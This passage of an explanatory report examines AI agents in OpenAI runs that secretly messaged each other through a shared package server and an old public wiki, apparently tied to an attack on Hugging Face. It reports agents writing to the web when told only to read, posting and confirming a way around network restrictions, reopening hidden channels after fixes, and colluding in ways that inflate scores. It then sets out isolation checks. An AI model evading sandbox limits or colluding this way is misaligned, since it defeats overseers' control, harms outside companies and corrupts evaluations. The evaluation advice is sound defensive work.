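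A relation-removal test would use the same tasks, model and budgets in two arrangements, one with a shared package server and the other with a separate server for each agent. Both would need a simulated internet so that the agents could not harm a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol could replace the withdrawn model, although the results might not carry over. If agents with separate servers attacked the simulated company as often as agents sharing one, the board would have mattered less than the number of agents.

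### Posts on a public wiki

Outside researchers had much less evidence about another group of agents. The self-published website collusion.wiki analyses about 18,000 posts that agents left on public wikis, mostly on an old, nearly abandoned German-language one. The agents had a timed research task with a series of questions, and were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. Many received questions that others had already answered, so they used the wiki to exchange answers. The site considers these agents distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

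| | Hugging Face incident | Public wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 1,200 runs | Over 3,700 self-chosen names |
| Messages | About 63,000, plus about 6,000 files | About 18,000 posts |
| Messages per agent or name | About 53 | About 5 |
| Record of agents' reasoning | Yes | No |
| Operator | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI, by inference |

The number of names on the wiki may differ from the number of agents. The agents made up names from features of their task and the date they had been told it was, so two agents with the same task and date could choose the same name. One agent could also use several names. The Hugging Face investigators resolved such doubts by matching messages to transcripts, but nobody outside the company that ran the wiki agents can do this for the wiki.

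Several kinds of evidence link the posts to OpenAI. Many of the names contain "OpenAI" or "OAI". About 17,000 edits on the main wiki seem to come from agents, and 98.5% of these came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. OpenAI's page-reading tool usually requested the same page within minutes of an edit. People using addresses registered to OpenAI began visiting on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return in July.

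The names are the weakest evidence, because any agent or person can type "OpenAI". Microsoft's cloud also has many other customers. The page requests are more specific, and the sudden stop after the visits is hard to explain if OpenAI had no control over the agents. Together they make OpenAI the most likely operator. However, collusion.wiki calls its findings preliminary and notes that the two reports on the Hugging Face incident do not explicitly mention the wiki. It also says it is unclear whether the task was part of training or a test. Because collusion.wiki has published the posts, other researchers can check the counts, but they cannot confirm who ran the agents.

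These records are evidence that agents used a channel to communicate. In one exchange, an agent posted a way around its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that the method worked. The posts don't show how many agents read such advice without replying. The site recorded 380,901 requests from OpenAI's page-reading tool in June, but that doesn't give the number of agents, because one agent can make many requests.

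### Isolation has to be tested

OpenAI had seen isolation fail two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note on the package server asking other agents for a file, and by the next day others had begun to find such notes. OpenAI says the agents used credentials it had given them and did not need to exploit a flaw. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert discovered that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

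Heavy use by the agents took the server offline on 4 July. OpenAI then removed the shared credentials from new runs, restricted what agents could request and switched to a new server. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. The first of the new runs in the investigators' dataset began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were exchanging messages again by a different route. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but this did not show that there were no others.

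Hidden contact between agents can distort even tests that aren't considered multi-agent, such as ExploitGym, which is meant to measure what one agent can do. Suppose 20 isolated agents attempt the same task and each has a 10% chance of solving it. On average, two will succeed. But if they can share a solution that works for all of them, all 20 can succeed once one does, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. The average score then rises from 10% to about 88%, although the model has not improved. An evaluator who treats the 20 runs as independent will also be far too confident in the result.

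Evaluators should therefore check isolation in every run, including single-agent tests, instead of assuming it. Before the run, they can place a harmless random marker in one sandbox and have that sandbox use every service that agents may use. They can then look from a second sandbox for the marker or any other trace of that activity. During the run, they can monitor shared services for text that one agent wrote and another retrieved. Afterwards, they can search the transcripts for signs that agents knew about each other. They should repeat the check after any repair, since another route may still be open.

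Sampling a few transcripts is not enough for a large run. If an evaluator reads 300 at random and finds no contact, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 300 of 30,000 agents (a common approximation for the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the sample size). Only 53 agents had posted on the main board after three hours, so a sample at that point would probably have missed them all. Searching the package server would have been much more effective, because the 1,188 messages they had already written were all in one place.

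Giving each agent its own server would remove this channel, but it could be expensive for tens of thousands of agents. A shared server that hides each agent's activity from the others would be cheaper. Restricting agents to installing software did not hide their activity at OpenAI, because the server let other agents see traces of each installation. OpenAI eventually removed the package server from its research environment.
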